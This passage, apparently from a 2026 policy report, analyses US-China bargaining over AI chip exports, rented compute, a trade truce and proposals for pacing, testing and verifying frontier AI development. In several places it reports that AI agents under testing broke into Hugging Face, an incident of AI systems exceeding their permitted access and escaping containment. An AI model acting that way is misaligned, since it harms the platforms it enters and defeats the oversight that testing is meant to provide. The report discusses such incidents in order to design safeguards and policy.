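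On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow sales of the much stronger H200, and of AMD's equivalent, in exchange for 25%. The conditions appear in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule that took effect on 15 January. The bureau, which is part of the Commerce Department, had previously presumed that it would refuse such licences. It now decides case by case, provided that the exporter meets several conditions:

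- The chip scores below 21,000 TPP and exchanges less than 6,500 gigabytes a second with its memory.
- Total exports of that chip to China and Macau, measured in TPP, are no more than half of what American customers have received since it went on sale.
- An independent American laboratory tests a sample from every shipment before it leaves the country.
- No military user gets access. The exporter must describe how the Chinese buyer screens its customers, and must list those that will use the chips remotely.
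- The sale does not delay any American order.

The United States collects the 25% payment through an import tariff rather than through this rule, because American law forbids taxes on exports. World Trade Scanner's *Trump Imposes Narrow 25% Tariff on A.I. Chips Re-Exported to China* describes how the chips, made in Asia, pass through the United States on their way to China and incur the tariff when they enter the United States. Trump (2026) proclaimed the tariff in *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* the day before the export rule took effect.

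AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) estimated that the cap of one half could still allow as many as two million sales, because American customers have bought so many H200s. The cap will probably rise slowly from now on as those customers move to newer chips. But if Washington later approved a newer chip on the same terms, that chip would have its own cap.

Beijing limited sales more than the cap did. Early in 2026 it told companies to pause their purchases, then allowed them only in "special circumstances", which seemed to mean university laboratories (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia still hasn’t sold a single H200 to China*). In April Lutnick told senators that the Chinese government was trying to keep investment "focused on their own domestic industry" (The Standard, *Nvidia has not yet sold its H200 AI chips to China*). In July the head of the export bureau, Jeffrey Kessler,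 called the quantity shipped so far "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 chips in August, the first substantial deliveries, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. China's planning agency was still approving each purchase separately and wanted most of the chips kept off the mainland. It directed buyers to Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run the chips. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, the company told Reuters, as reported in The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

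Chinese companies seem to want the chips. Nvidia and AMD had asked for permission to ship 3.4 million of them, about four times what Washington approved. But planners in Beijing are hesitating, perhaps partly because the American conditions require buyers to disclose their remote customers to the US government.

Basic facts about the offer were also secret. Press reports put the limit for each buyer at 75,000 or 100,000 chips, but the licensing data that the House committee released on 19 November 2026 shows approvals of 150,000 for Tencent. Any agreement would need a more reliable way to count chips.

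### The rule on rented computing and the trade truce

While most of the licensed chips went undelivered, Chinese companies rented American chips in other countries. The rule of 16 November 2026 restricts such rentals. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. That is the power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), while a large model may need tens of thousands. Linked data centres count as one, so a company can't stay under the limit by spreading its work across them.

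The rule covers the United Arab Emirates as well as the five countries that need new licences for chip shipments, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Companies headquartered in the United States can avoid the new licence in the five countries by reporting monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. The rule almost immediately led the Chinese developer Moonshot AI to cancel a $150 million lease of Nvidia chips, and it reportedly led Samsung and TSMC to pause some shipments to Chinese customers, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. approved exports of nearly 879,000 advanced AI chips to Chinese firms*.

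In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China responded a month later with sweeping export controls on rare earths. Both governments suspended these measures under a trade truce they reached in Busan, South Korea. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the American rule for one year, until 9 November 2026, unless the government extended the suspension. Neither government had to repeal its measure or admit that it had been a mistake.

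Bessent announced on 23 September 2026 that the truce would run until 10 January 2027, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). On 9 November, China extended the suspension of its own measures, as AsiaOne reported in *China extends US trade truce by 2 months* (2026). The governments also discussed each cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods, but had not finished that deal by mid-November.

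Two months is too short for a company deciding where to build a data centre. But the truce shows that both governments will suspend export controls in exchange for concessions, as long as the old rules return by default.

### Why chips stayed out of the AI talks

After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the US trade representative said they had not discussed chip export controls (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). Bessent's September talks on an AI dialogue were also separate from the trade negotiations. The reasons for keeping these issues apart are only partly known.

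One likely reason is that putting chips on the agenda, as the Chinese delegation wanted in Geneva in 2024, would let Chinese negotiators ask for chips in return for every safety measure, including those that would benefit China anyway.

A compromise would also require Washington to say which controls it is willing to bargain away. Rhodium Group distinguishes foundational controls, meant to hold back China's chip industry, from transactional ones, meant for bargaining. Controls on chipmaking machines are foundational, while officials have described the H20 ban both ways. This ambiguity helps American negotiators, but it would be hard to maintain with allies. Japan and the Netherlands have accepted losses on the understanding that the controls protect everyone's security, and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *Don't Panic Yet Over AI Chip Sales to China*, expects them to ask why they should keep accepting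 those losses if Washington allows chip sales to China.

Members of the American cabinet also disagree with each other. Bessent has complained about the Commerce Department's delays in restricting some Nvidia chips. Commerce issued the November rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed its drafting. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA in *Warm embrace, fragile truce* that Chinese officials "don't really know who they can talk to". Trump postponed tougher limits before the November summit because he did not want to insult his hosts.

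China's account of that summit did not mention chips either, so the silence may suit both governments for now. A mediator would probably do better to raise chips in the trade talks, where both governments have already bargained over export controls.

### Rival designs for chip sales

AI Frontiers assumes that the Trump administration wants to sell chips and proposes two limits. The United States would sell only chips no more powerful than the best widely available Chinese chip, and would cap their number so that total American compute stays about eight or nine times China's. It estimates the current ratio at between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. Strictly applied, the first limit would today be near 12,000 TPP and exclude the H200, which has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's best chip. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, would set a stricter cap on numbers, allowing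 sales only while the ratio is at least 10 to 1.

Nobody knows the actual ratio. If the target is 9 to 1, the true ratio is 12 to 1 and nothing else changes, China could import chips equal to a third of all the compute it already has. If the true ratio is 9 to 1, it could import none. The error could easily be that large. The American government estimated Huawei's output for 2025 at 200,000 AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. AI Frontiers acknowledges this uncertainty and suggests deciding in advance which mistake would be worse. That may work for an American policy, but an agreement would also require Beijing to promise in writing to stay eight or nine times behind. A fixed number of chips could have the same effect for a year or two without that written promise.

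Rhodium Group calls the broader idea a sliding scale, in which American companies may sell better chips as Chinese chips improve. It contrasts this with the "freeze-in-place" controls of 2022, which set a fixed limit to make the American lead as wide as possible. Supporters of the sliding scale argue that a fixed limit hands the Chinese market to Huawei as soon as Huawei's chips surpass that limit. Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. Trump's version ties the limit to progress in American chips instead of Chinese ones. He suggested in November that China might get Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced.

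China's drive for self-reliance is the main problem. Rhodium Group points out that if each Chinese advance makes Washington relax its limits, Beijing has another reason to fund them. Beijing would also keep funding Huawei after American chips arrived, because it would still fear losing access to them. Phillips-Robins similarly expects Beijing to make companies keep buying Huawei's chips and use foreign ones to fill the gaps. On this view, American chips can win some customers but can't create the dependence that would justify selling them. Beijing's handling of the H200 since then fits that prediction well.

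American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China’s Globalization Playbook* calls for a ban on selling China advanced chips and the machines to make them, with mandatory checks on the location of chips sold elsewhere. It argues that China has repeatedly opened its market only until its own companies had learned enough, as it did with solar panels and electric cars. It also argues that the line between civilian and military AI is meaningless, because the same software can run a company's supply chain or an army's. A mediator who relies on a clause on permitted uses needs an answer to that argument.

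A total ban would confirm the buyer's suspicion that supplies might stop. It would presumably also strengthen the Chinese drive for self-reliance, which Rhodium Group says the 2022 controls "turbocharged." Supporters' better reply is that China can't become self-reliant without chipmaking machines, about 90% of which come from American, Japanese and Dutch companies. But the plan would then depend on allied governments. Restricting the machines would also invite retaliation, since analysts expect Beijing to see the MATCH Act, a bill now before Congress that would limit their sale, as a red line. A ban offers China nothing as a compromise, and it matters to a mediator mainly because many members of Congress would compare any other deal with it.

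Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) instead link trade to the speed of AI development. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, they argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose offering trade in return for pacing and being prepared to threaten throttling if China refuses. This would at least give Beijing a reason to discuss pacing, which a demand for caution alone doesn't.

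The deal's threat of further restrictions is weaker than its offer of chips. When Washington extended its restrictions in September 2025, China responded within weeks, and both governments backed down. That is encouraging for a truce, but not for a plan in which only one side gives way. The offer is flawed too, because Beijing has been turning chips away, and any it did accept would speed up the development the deal is meant to slow. Renting computing power to China might work better than selling it chips, since the United States could cut off access if China broke the pacing terms.

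Phillips-Robins thinks the number of chips matters far more than the type. He cites an estimate that unrestricted sales of more than two million H200s would shrink the American advantage in installed compute from over 10 times to between 1.2 and 5 times. Selling a couple of hundred thousand would leave most of that advantage intact, partly because they would replace chips that Chinese companies now smuggle or rent. He suggests licensing small batches and holding back each one until Beijing delivers something in return, such as rare earths. This is the easiest of these ideas to turn into a term sheet, though Beijing will want to be able to withhold its own deliveries too.

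### What a WTO case can settle

China has also tried adjudication, filing a complaint at the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 12 December 2022, two months after the United States imposed its first broad chip controls. China argued that the controls broke WTO rules against discrimination and export restrictions. The United States replied that national security was not a matter for the WTO to judge. The complaint has not produced a ruling.

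A WTO panel would ask whether the controls are legal. Much would depend on an exception that lets a government take measures it considers necessary for essential security. In December 2022, panels in two other cases rejected the American view that each government alone decides when the exception applies, and Washington rejected their findings. A losing government can also file an appeal that nobody can hear, because the United States has blocked the appointment of appeal judges, leaving too few for a quorum since December 2019.

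A mediator can help the two governments negotiate how many chips are sold, to whom and in return for what, without settling their legal disagreement. The talks can also cover rare earths and tariffs, which a WTO panel hearing China's complaint could not trade against the chip controls. WTO rules let the parties request mediation at any point in a dispute and let the director-general offer it. China could keep its complaint on file during the talks as a reminder of its legal position.

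### An illustrative term sheet

The terms below would last one year. The quantity is 4 billion TPP, or about 250,000 H200s, which is near the level that Phillips-Robins thinks would preserve the American advantage. It is less than a third of what Washington has approved and more than twelve times what has reportedly arrived. The mediator should check the quantity against an engineering estimate of civilian needs, so that it does not rest only on an American argument.

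| Term | Draft | Washington would probably refuse | Beijing would probably refuse | Could survive refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Chips below 21,000 TPP and 6,500 gigabytes a second, with no change during the year | Selling anything better than Chinese chips, if Congress insists on a peg | A permanent limit to older chips | The units and the laboratory test |
| Quantity | 4 billion TPP in four equal instalments; chips bought and chips rented abroad both count | A guaranteed number | Counting rented chips | One budget for buying and renting |
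| Buyers | No military users; a joint group answers questions about doubtful buyers within 30 days | Taking a buyer's word that its use is civilian | The Pentagon's list of military companies, which includes Alibaba and Tencent | The procedure for doubtful buyers |
| Reporting | Exporters and data centres send quarterly figures on chips, places and main users to a neutral office, which publishes only totals | Giving licence data to an outside body | Naming remote users | The reporting form |
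| Minerals | China grants one-year general licences to civilian buyers of rare earths, gallium and germanium | Little, though it would ask for longer | Giving up approval of each shipment | The definition of a civilian buyer |
| Standstill | No new controls on chips, chipmaking machines or minerals without 60 days' notice | Any limit on its response to smuggling | Leaving the existing controls in place | The notice period |
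| Review | Officials meet in month nine to extend, change or end the terms | Little | Little | The date |
| Return | Without agreement by month twelve, or after two missed reports, both sides' old rules come back | Leaving delivered chips in China | Relying on a supply that can stop | The clause itself |

Delivering the chips in instalments limits how many China would keep if the agreement failed. If it failed after three months, China would have at most 62,500 more H200s than before, and the United States would have received three months of minerals. Rented computing would stop when the old rules returned, perhaps with a 90-day delay so that customers could move their work. How the neutral office would check the reports is a separate problem.

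Beijing might care more about the standstill than about the chips, because the standstill would delay new limits on chipmaking machines. It would also be Washington's weakest promise, because Trump could instruct the Commerce Department to wait but can't bind the new Congress that convenes in January 2027. The draft could state this limitation openly and let China suspend its mineral licences if a law imposing new limits on the machines took effect.

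Letting China use its budget to rent chips abroad might also help. Chinese planners have wanted licensed H200s kept off the mainland, and Washington could still cut off access to rented chips. But these chips would still compete with Huawei for customers, so Beijing might allow only part of the budget to be used abroad.

If both governments refused the whole sheet, its counting rules might still be useful. The November rule already measures rented computing in TPP, and the Commerce Department is accepting comments on it until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A mediator could submit the reporting form and the method for adding up bought and rented chips as a comment, leaving out the quantity and the mineral terms. Chinese officials would have no reason to endorse an American regulation, but they would already know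 the definitions the next time someone proposed a quantity.

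## Drafting a compromise on how fast and how safely AI is developed

Anyone drafting a compromise on AI development first has to decide what a limit would apply to, whereas governments that disagree about chips can negotiate over a number. That means choosing what triggers a duty, what the duty is, who must carry it out, which questions to postpone and which words to leave vague. Proposals from 2026 range from a page of requests by national leaders to a ten-year halt in training that would be enforced through chip design.

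### The call from 20 countries and the European Union

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched a joint statement on frontier AI (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries and the European Union signed it. They want companies to test models before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

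The call is not binding. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that it contains no thresholds and sets up no testing regime. It also does not ask for a slowdown, although European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, who signed it, had called for pacing five days earlier, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Leaving pacing out probably made it easier to collect signatures.

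The United States, China, India, Britain, France and Japan did not sign, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The testing rule would therefore mostly affect companies whose governments did not sign. But this doesn't show that those governments object to every demand. In May 2024, the United States and India signed a statement in Seoul on severe AI risks, while China was not on the UK government's published list of signatories. Nine months later, China and India signed a softer statement in Paris on open and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain did not, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit*. The American government had changed in between, so the wording may not explain why the United States signed only the first statement.

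India signed both earlier texts. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) notes that India has long argued that AI governance must not freeze the gap between leading countries and the rest. The September call mentions that concern, but India evidently preferred not to commit itself.

Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan did sign, so three of the states that might mediate have taken a public position, though it is probably too mild to disqualify them.

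### What should trigger a duty

A compute threshold is the easiest trigger to write, because developers know before training starts roughly how many operations they will use. But training is no longer the only way to improve a model's performance. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes how a model that stayed below 10²⁵ operations in training can still perform at the frontier if its operator spends more computing on each task. The model might reason at length, produce many answers from which the operator keeps the best, or work as an agent with tools. A threshold that counts only training compute leaves out this additional computing. If the drafter counts both, somebody has to decide whether a model that millions of people use counts as larger than an identical one that nobody uses.

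A compute threshold affects the United States and China differently. A ceiling just above today's largest training runs would stop American developers first and give Chinese developers time to catch up, so the United States would have more reason to refuse it. China would have more reason to refuse a draft that limited each country to its current share of compute.

A capability trigger is closer to what people fear. The Seoul statement singled out models that could help non-state actors acquire chemical or biological weapons. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) mentions a Chinese proposal for joint testing, and possibly regulation, of capabilities that could cause serious harm. This is the most promising overlap between the two governments, because neither wants terrorists to have such a model. But somebody has to run the tests, and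 a foreign tester would learn a good deal about the model. The results also come only after the developer has trained the model.

The third option is to wait for an incident, because a government finds a risk harder to dismiss once it is no longer hypothetical. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and the signatories of the September call cited incidents of this kind. But the duty begins only after the damage, and the two governments have no common definition of an AI incident. The Tribune contrasts this with the 1963 nuclear hotline, whose users both knew what a nuclear incident looked like.

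A compromise can combine these triggers. Developers could be required to test models above a compute threshold, and a dangerous test result or an incident could trigger any further duty. An inaccurate threshold would then do less harm, since crossing it would only lead to a test.

### Testing and slowing

Notification is the least demanding duty, and the United States and China have accepted a version of it. Testing before release has wide support, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing. A draft that covers such cases needs a rule on how securely developers must contain a model during testing. It should also cover models that a company uses internally and never releases.

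A duty to slow down is hard to agree on because each side would accept it only if the other did. Treasury Secretary Bessent said on 8 September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Anthropic has faced the same problem with its competitors. In 2023 it promised to halt work that might be dangerous. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026), it loosened that promise in 2026 and would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. In June it called for a system through which governments and developers could slow down together.

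A neutral drafter could propose the same terms as an AI company without inviting suspicion about its financial motives. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), a commentary from China's Fudan University, pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares only days before its June call for a pause.

In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back international efforts to pace automated AI research, meaning research that AI systems do themselves. According to Fortune (2026), they wanted tools that could verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at once. They did not say what those rules should be.

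The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, tried to turn the idea into an agenda for the September talks between the two governments. It suggested that they:

- set up an emergency line for AI safety concerns;
- define a "genuine security threat" that would justify slowing down later;
- create a working group on pacing and announce the date of its next meeting;
- declare that research on aligning and controlling AI should be public;
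- issue a joint statement from Trump and Xi on the loss of control over AI.

The think tank wanted the American delegation to begin with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face break-in and take questions. It argues that China would be interested because an out-of-control AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power, and because Beijing probably worries most about an American company releasing a model too quickly. This is plausible, though it rests on an outsider's reading of the party's interests.

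None of the five steps would slow AI development. The proposal postpones any duty to slow down until the two sides have defined the threat, and they could argue over the definition for years. Its suggestion to publish safety research would be useful sooner. The think tank argues that publishing might help the United States even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers could use the methods to make their widely downloaded models safer. A sceptic would reply that methods for controlling a model can also make it more useful, so companies would argue about which results count as safety research.

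The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its talks with Beijing to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. The two governments could then slow AI development if needed without designing the whole arrangement during a crisis. This may be easier to accept than a slowdown now, but a government that opposes slowing down could still see the preparation as a step towards it.

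### A pause built into the chips

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers in the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a "hardwired" pause on training frontier models. Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, published in Nautilus. Factories would stop making chips that can train such models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run an existing model but lack the operations needed to train a new one efficiently. Some of these chips could have an approved model built permanently into their circuits.

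Governments would meanwhile register the existing training chips, check that nobody was using them to train new frontier models, and phase them out as the new chips arrived. Fithian and Holliday think the pause could last about ten years. During that time, people could keep using AI, and researchers might still train models for declared scientific work at internationally governed sites.

The proposal relies on training needing many advanced chips, which few companies can make. Fithian estimates that OpenAI needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and one German company supplies the mirrors for those machines. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that only three companies make the fast memory these chips need, and concludes that halting production is feasible. But *The Closing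 Window* (2026) considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold, so the old chips could be the proposal's weak point.

Halting the production of training chips, as well as training itself, helps keep a pause safe for longer because it slows the buildup of compute. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that a pause holds only while each country has time to respond if the other secretly resumes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cheater needs 12 months to gain a decisive lead and its rival needs eight months to notice and catch up. If both countries keep buying chips during the pause and the cheater's compute doubles, it might need only six months. The pause would then be unsafe even before anyone cheated.

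Fithian and Holliday, writing in Mint with the economist Barry Eichengreen, acknowledge that better training algorithms could make cheating on the pause easier to hide. *Beyond Training* suggests that operators can also get more from an existing model by giving it more computing power for each task. Inference-only chips would provide that power. The pause might therefore prevent a new generation of models while allowing the current one to become considerably more capable in use.

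Both governments have reasons to refuse. Fithian says all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI, and Beijing would have to stop making training chips while it was still behind. The owners of approved models could also become protected monopolists, as the three authors concede, and most of those owners would probably be American. Washington would have to give up the chance to extend its lead, and Nvidia would lose its most valuable product line.

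The plan depends on the assumption that both countries want to pause if they can be confident that the other is pausing. A mediator cannot make them want this by improving the draft. The plan is more useful as preparation for a time when a serious incident has changed both governments' minds, because chip designers and inspectors would need to start work well before then.

### Who is bound

A draft can put duties on companies, their governments or the countries that supply chips. The US government prefers voluntary promises by companies. Days after Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, rejected centralised international control at the Security Council, American AI companies signed a White House accord. According to The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, they pledged to monitor their models internally, set up teams to verify the monitoring, hire outside auditors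 and have independent board members oversee the work. Trump called the pledges "morally binding".

The American case rests mainly on the fear that a slowdown would help China, but the history of cyber rules provides another argument. A UN expert group first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to agree on 11 voluntary norms for governments' behaviour online. The next round deadlocked, and the norms are still not binding. The Indian Express takes this as a reason to write AI rules faster and with China's participation, but an American official could just as well cite it as a reason not to write them through the UN.

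The US government accepts some controls on AI. In June 2026 it restricted foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, and both were off the market for several weeks. The administration has also built what the Center for American Progress calls a secret licensing system. It might therefore accept an agreement in which each government regulates its own companies, provided that no foreign body can overrule its decisions.

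Beijing regulates AI companies tightly at home, with registries of algorithms, rules for generative AI and compulsory labels on synthetic content. Abroad, it describes AI as part of every country's right to development. In July, Xi said AI should always remain under human control. Beijing can favor UN rules and still keep tight control at home, because the state decides what Chinese companies may do, while a UN forum gives developing countries a voice and prevents Washington from writing the rules alone.

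Beijing's absence from the September call is therefore a little surprising, since the call also refers the question to UN members. China's reasons are not public, but it may have disliked the demand that outside evaluators get access to its companies' models, or wanted governments to work through WAICO, which it had launched two months earlier.

Amodei's pacing plan conflicts with the Chinese position in a different way. It begins with independent reviewers inside companies, then moves to common standards among democracies and finally to global agreements, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. China would join last, under rules written by others. The plan may suit companies that want to start at home, but a mediator who adopted that order would probably lose Beijing's support.

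Chinese state media demanded equal rules and outside audits for American companies, and also wanted the September talks to distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the demand about its companies, citing investigations by American states and an Illinois law on independent audits. That seems too generous, because the Illinois audits don't begin until January 2028, the federal licensing framework is secret, and the companies' accord is voluntary.

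Negotiators need to decide separately how to treat open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, and Washington has exempted them from its release framework. American developers can therefore complain that they face more restrictions at home than their Chinese competitors do. A ban on open models would look to Beijing like an attack on its main AI strategy. A better draft would require the same tests for open and closed models, but open models would have to be tested before release because a developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

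### What to postpone

A drafter can postpone questions whose answers are unknown, such as how much evidence would justify a slowdown, and questions that would end the talks if raised, such as chip controls. The mediator can leave chip controls to the trade talks.

In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a commentary for Brookings, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that officials and technical experts exchange methods for assessing and reducing a few risks, such as cyberattacks, weapons misuse and dangerous errors in critical infrastructure. They would postpone nearly everything else, including open-source restrictions, access to American models and export controls. Neither side would act in return for a concession from the other. MacCarthy and Schonander compare this to the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, where they think the governments negotiated only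 the timing and context of the announcement.

The advantage of this approach is that a government loses nothing if its counterpart stops taking part. But for the same reason it can't produce a slowdown, which neither government would choose alone. It is better suited to testing, where a country benefits from better methods whatever its rival does.

Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, also wants talks that cover only safety, but expects little from them for now. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May 2026 summit, he argues that China is only about eight months behind the United States, believes it can catch up and treats safety talks as a way to get technology. He adds that China has always distrusted arms control and, unlike the United States and the Soviet Union in 1963, has not been through anything like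 the Cuban missile crisis that would change its mind.

McGuire proposes tightening export controls until the American lead reaches 18 or 24 months. He argues that China would then fear American AI enough to accept limits in return for modest limits on the United States. His account of Chinese suspicion fits what happened in Geneva in 2024, but his remedy is less convincing. Beijing responded to the tighter controls of 2025 with controls on rare earths, and the United States would have less reason to limit itself if it had a two-year lead.

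| Proposal | Trigger | Duty | Who is bound | Postponed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September call | Release of a model, incidents and capability thresholds | Test, report and explore a UN institution | Nobody yet | The thresholds and any slowdown |
| Center for American Progress | A "genuine security threat" | Talk, publish safety research and perhaps slow down later | Both governments | The meaning of pacing |
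| Hardwired pause | The agreement itself | Stop training frontier models for about ten years | Both countries and chip suppliers | What happens after the pause |
| MacCarthy and Schonander | None | Exchange technical methods | Nobody | Treaties and shared norms |
| McGuire | A much larger American lead | Talk now and accept limits later | Both governments eventually | Any agreement on limits |

### Which words to leave vague

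The eight neutral states' 1962 test-ban proposal left it unclear whether a country had to admit inspectors, and the nuclear powers then argued about what it meant. A mediator should leave the parties' motives vague but specify exactly what each must do. American and Chinese officials can both agree to keep AI under human control, even if one side is worried about losing control of models and the other about political order. But if they promise to report incidents within three days, they should define "incident".

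"Pacing" is useful in a preamble because each government can read it differently. In Washington it could mean companies delaying a release until their tests are finished, and in Beijing it could mean the state managing risk. It would be a poor word for setting out an obligation, because each government could claim to be complying while training continued as fast as before.

Some terms are less settled than they look. The Center for American Progress cites researcher Zilan Qian's finding that "loss of control" has many definitions in China. In September the White House said that Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". That could suggest that their dialogue covers only the most advanced systems, or it could just be Trump's preferred phrase. A drafter should list the systems the text covers rather than rely on either label.

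### How UN facilitators narrowed a text until it passed

In 2025 the UN General Assembly had to write the terms for two bodies it had already decided to create: a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, led the drafting. In February they circulated a paper listing points from the consultations, with the caveat that these were not necessarily proposed wording (United Nations, 2025). The first full draft followed on 19 March.

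They then kept one text and revised it after hearing the delegations, much as Carter's team had done at Camp David. In a letter of 4 June, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) explained that they combined members' edits with "bridging proposals" of their own where members disagreed. The drafts differed most on who would choose the scientists and whether governments would have to negotiate a political text:

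| Draft | Choosing the panel | Political text on AI governance |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts and the Assembly elects 40 advisers | None, only a summary by the co-chairs |
| First revision, 15 May | A committee of 20 appoints 40 members | A declaration that the Assembly adopts |
| Second revision, 4 June | The Secretary-General recommends 40 and the Assembly appoints them | A chapter in a later review |
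| Third revision, 24 June | The same, with at most two members per nationality | A separate resolution |
| Fourth revision, 17 July | The same, with at most two members per affiliation | Negotiations on a declaration |
| Final text, 26 August | The same, with at most two members per nationality or affiliation | Consultations on "common understandings" |

Civil-society groups warned in Article 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025) that the zero draft's large advisory committee could weaken the experts' findings. The first revision omitted that committee. It added a Plenary on AI, which CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) described as a new body of the Assembly that would meet twice a year and elect half of the appointment committee. The facilitators removed both the plenary and the appointment committee three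 weeks later.

That cut did not produce agreement. The G77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, said they could not support the second revision and wanted more help with national AI policies, according to Global Partners Digital's *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025). The third revision added a paragraph on helping countries build capacity, put open models on the Dialogue's agenda, brought back a political text and made clearer that the resolution did not cover military AI.

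On 17 July, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) put the fourth revision under a silence procedure, meaning that it would count as agreed unless a delegation objected by 1 pm the next day. Another revision followed on 1 August, so a delegation presumably objected. The final text, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), replaced negotiations on a declaration with consultations. The Assembly adopted it without a vote.

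The facilitators gave up the new plenary, the independent appointment committee and the promise of a negotiated declaration. There were smaller changes too. The zero draft had asked the panel to assess AI's "capabilities" and identify "model biases", but neither phrase, both quoted in comments by the international business organisation ICC (2025), is in the final text. The Dialogue also received no new money from the UN's regular budget (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026, *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*).

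What remained was still useful. The panel has 40 members and must produce an annual report, and after the Hugging Face break-in it warned publicly that existing safeguards were unravelling. But Tech Policy Press argued in July 2026 that the panel had yet to show how it would stay independent of governments and companies. The United States raised no objection in August 2025 but later opposed the panel's appointment. A mediator between Washington and Beijing therefore has reason to ask each government privately what it will do under the text before treating the lack of an objection as consent.

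### A possible first draft

A draft agreement could start with each of the two governments naming an institute to test models that its companies train with more than an agreed amount of compute, whether the weights are open or closed. The institutes could at first test for just two dangerous capabilities: helping a non-state actor make a chemical or biological weapon, and breaking into other organisations' computers without being told to. They would test each model in a secure setting, before the company releases it or uses it widely inside the company.

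If a model showed either capability, its government would notify the other within ten days and decide under its own law what to do. The notice would name the capability but reveal nothing about how the model worked. A working group would have six months to propose what evidence should lead both governments to slow down, and neither would have to accept its proposal. The text would not cover chips, military systems or a permanent international institution.

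Washington might refuse to tell Beijing anything about an unreleased model, and Beijing might refuse to delay open models or complain that the text did not change the chip controls. The mediator could then drop the notices and keep the tests, which each government could run for its own benefit. Even if both governments rejected the whole text, their institutes could still use the two definitions and compare methods in unofficial talks.

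## Checking compliance: what can be verified about chips and training

If two governments each promised that their own institute would test every large model, neither could easily tell whether the other had kept its word or whether a company had trained a model in secret. Inspectors could start counting chips and visiting data centres almost immediately. Devices that would show what the chips are doing are still prototypes, and there is no dependable way to find a small data centre that a government wants to hide.

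### Turning a promise into something an inspector can check

An agreement might prohibit both countries from using untested frontier models. Inspectors could not check compliance until the drafters had defined "frontier" and "untested". The drafters might define a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and a tested model as one on which a named institute has run an agreed set of tests. Each country would then be claiming that it has listed every large group of AI chips it controls, that none of those chips carried out an undeclared training run above the threshold, and that the models its companies use are the ones the institute tested.

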